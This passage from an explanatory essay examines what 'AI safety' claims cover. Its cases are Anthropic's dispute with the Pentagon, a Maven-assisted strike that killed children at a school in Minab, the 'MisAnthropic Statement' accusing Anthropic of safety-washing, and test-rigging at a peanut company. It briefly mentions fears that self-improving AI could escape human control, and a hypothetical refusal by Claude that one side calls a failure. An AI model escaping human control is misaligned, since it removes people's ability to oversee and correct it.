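- On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

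The two sides disagree about which losses to prevent. The Pentagon fears that a supplier could change or restrict a system that soldiers depend on, while Anthropic fears what soldiers or their commanders might do with it. Anthropic's control over its model helps guard against such misuse, but it also creates the risk that worries the Pentagon. If Claude refused to help monitor American citizens, Anthropic could call the refusal a safety feature and the Pentagon could call it a failure.

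The error-based conception can't settle this dispute, which is about whether the designer's intention should prevail over the customer's. Costa observes that Dario Amodei's 2016 paper defined its problem in a way that excluded the political questions Amodei now emphasises. He was a researcher at Google when he wrote it, and no customer was asking to use his work in a war.

Anthropic has demanded limits, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers, says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. The index's reviewers flagged the shift as an emerging risk of current harm.

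### The school in Minab

A claim about a model may reveal little about a military operation, as a strike in Iran shows. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

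Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but it isn't known whether Claude played any part in this strike. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei didn't know what role, if any, Claude had, and that he said a human makes the final decision.

Until the findings are public, nobody outside the investigation can say how much the software contributed. The statements so far could all be true. If an old database listed the school as a military building, Maven could have processed the entry correctly and a person could have approved it.

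Amodei's assurance about human decisions also lacks the detail needed to judge how much protection it offers. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, though reviewers may have had longer for each, since many people may have worked in parallel and examined some targets weeks earlier. A review protects a school only if the reviewer has time to check the intelligence, a recent image to check it against and the authority to stop the strike. The thresholds in a system card don't cover any of these conditions.

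The developer's chief executive didn't know whether his product was involved, which matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to catch misuse by monitoring accounts works only if the company hosting a model can see what customers do with it. If it can't, it has to rely on customers' good faith to follow the prohibitions in its usage policy.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic was due to go public, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint declaration against the company, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and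 lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests.

The signatories have little else in common. They include Nobel and Turing prize winners and Guillaume Verdon, who is known online as Beff Jezos and campaigns for faster technological progress (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Nate Soares, whose institute has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, and Rumman Chowdhury, who works on auditing AI systems, also signed. People who disagree about nearly every question of AI policy can still agree that a company's reputation for safety is undeserved, though perhaps for incompatible reasons.

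The same five questions can be asked of the statement, although it claims danger rather than safety. The losses it warns of are concentrated power and loss of control, and it concerns a company's strategy rather than any product. It does not compare how dangerous companies are. Its preamble says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and that it singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company. The statement therefore gives a customer no reason to think that Claude is more dangerous than a competitor's model. The Future of Life Institute's index, which does compare companies, gave its failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

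When Anthropic revised the policy, it defended its weaker pledge by arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without strong ones. The company is claiming only that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier than with a less careful developer in its place, not that its models meet a fixed standard.

That could be true, but it is very hard to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had paused. Every developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. The signatories have a good case that this is a weaker promise than the public is likely to take "safety company" to mean, but they have not shown that a pause by Anthropic alone would have made anyone safer.

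### Cover for harm, or an honest limit?

Critics have long suspected that calling AI systems safe protects companies more than the public. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Roel Dobbe argued that developers' methods give their models only a "safety veneer". Khlaaf and Deepak P have made related criticisms. Dobbe also thinks that certifying the most advanced models would mainly help companies keep their products secret.

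Dobbe draws his warning from the Peanut Corporation of America, which sold peanuts contaminated with salmonella despite a certification system. When tests came back positive, its chief executive had staff repeat them until one was negative, and the company reused old negative results to hide new positive ones. Nine people died, and the chief executive was sentenced to 28 years in prison. Dobbe expects AI companies to find similar ways to test and retest their models, though he gives no evidence that any had done so.

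The peanut case is a better argument against letting the seller control the tests than against testing. Salmonella tests work, and honest testing would have stopped the shipments. A test for misuse of an AI model is harder to get right, but the developer still shouldn't control it. Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead such tests because a developer has a reason not to look for serious misuses. If it finds one, it may have no way to prevent it, and would then have to admit that it released the model knowing about the problem.

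The reply to the critics is that no test covers everything, so an honest claim has to be limited. Because Waymo specified surface streets, injuries and human drivers, the IIHS could make its own comparison, and anyone could see that the record didn't extend to freeways. A vaguer promise that the cars were safe would have been harder to test or disprove. If Waymo had also had to account for lost taxi jobs before publishing a crash rate, it probably wouldn't have published one.

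This defence is convincing for specified claims, but most of the claims critics object to aren't specified. "AI safety company" and "safe frontier model" don't specify a loss, use or comparison, so no event could clearly prove them false. Problems often start when people treat a specific result as support for a general label. A company may have excellent evidence that its model won't help a novice make a virus, and a government buyer may conclude that the model is safe for choosing targets.

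Safety claims can lose their exclusions without anyone lying, as a press officer shortens a 200-page document to a sentence and a journalist shortens the sentence to a headline. Companies could make this less likely by printing the main exclusions next to the headline figure, as drug makers must with side effects. They have a commercial incentive not to, which is one reason outside evaluators matter. The evaluators need scrutiny too. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2024 that until recently much of the evidence on biological risks from language models had come from groups funded by a few effective altruism organisations.
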